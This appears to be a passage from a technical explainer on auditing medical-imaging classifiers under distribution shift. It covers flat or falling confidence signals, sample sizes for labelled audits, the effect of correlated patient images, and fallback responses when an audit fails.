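One warning sign is a score that stays flat while the inputs change, for example after a hospital replaces a scanner. The model may still be accurate, or the score may not respond to the change. A test for changed inputs can't show which is true. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, two standard tests detected a shift in every task but couldn't distinguish tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked.

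Another sign to watch for is a fall in deferrals as adaptation proceeds, which may mean that the model has improved or that entropy minimisation has made it overconfident. Comparing the model with its unadapted copy shows whether the updates caused the fall, but labels are needed to tell whether the updates helped.

The most direct check is to label a random sample of accepted cases. In the cost example, accepting 900 cases is cheaper than deferring everything only if fewer than 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. If the error rate were 5%, a sample of 59 cases would contain no errors with probability $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so an error-free sample of that size is good evidence that the rate is below 5%.

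This test is strict, because a system with a 2% error rate would pass it only 30% of the time. Allowing up to eight errors in a sample of 300 is more practical. A system with a 2% error rate would then pass 85% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would pass only 3% of the time.

These figures apply to independent cases. Images from one patient may share the same problem, so the thousands of test images that Mehmood and colleagues took from 16 patients provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would. An audit should therefore include many patients, ideally with one image from each. Rare groups, such as patients with lobular tumours, need their own samples because an overall sample would contain too few of them.

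The labels can also help find errors in later cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model on recent labelled data to recognise inputs the old model is likely to get wrong. This second model can learn where the old one is confidently wrong, unlike a score computed only from the old model's outputs.

If the audit fails, the operator can defer every case until the system is safe to use again. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) treats adaptation as one of many possible responses to an alarm. Others include setting a stricter threshold, recalibrating on new labels, restoring the saved copy and retraining the model.
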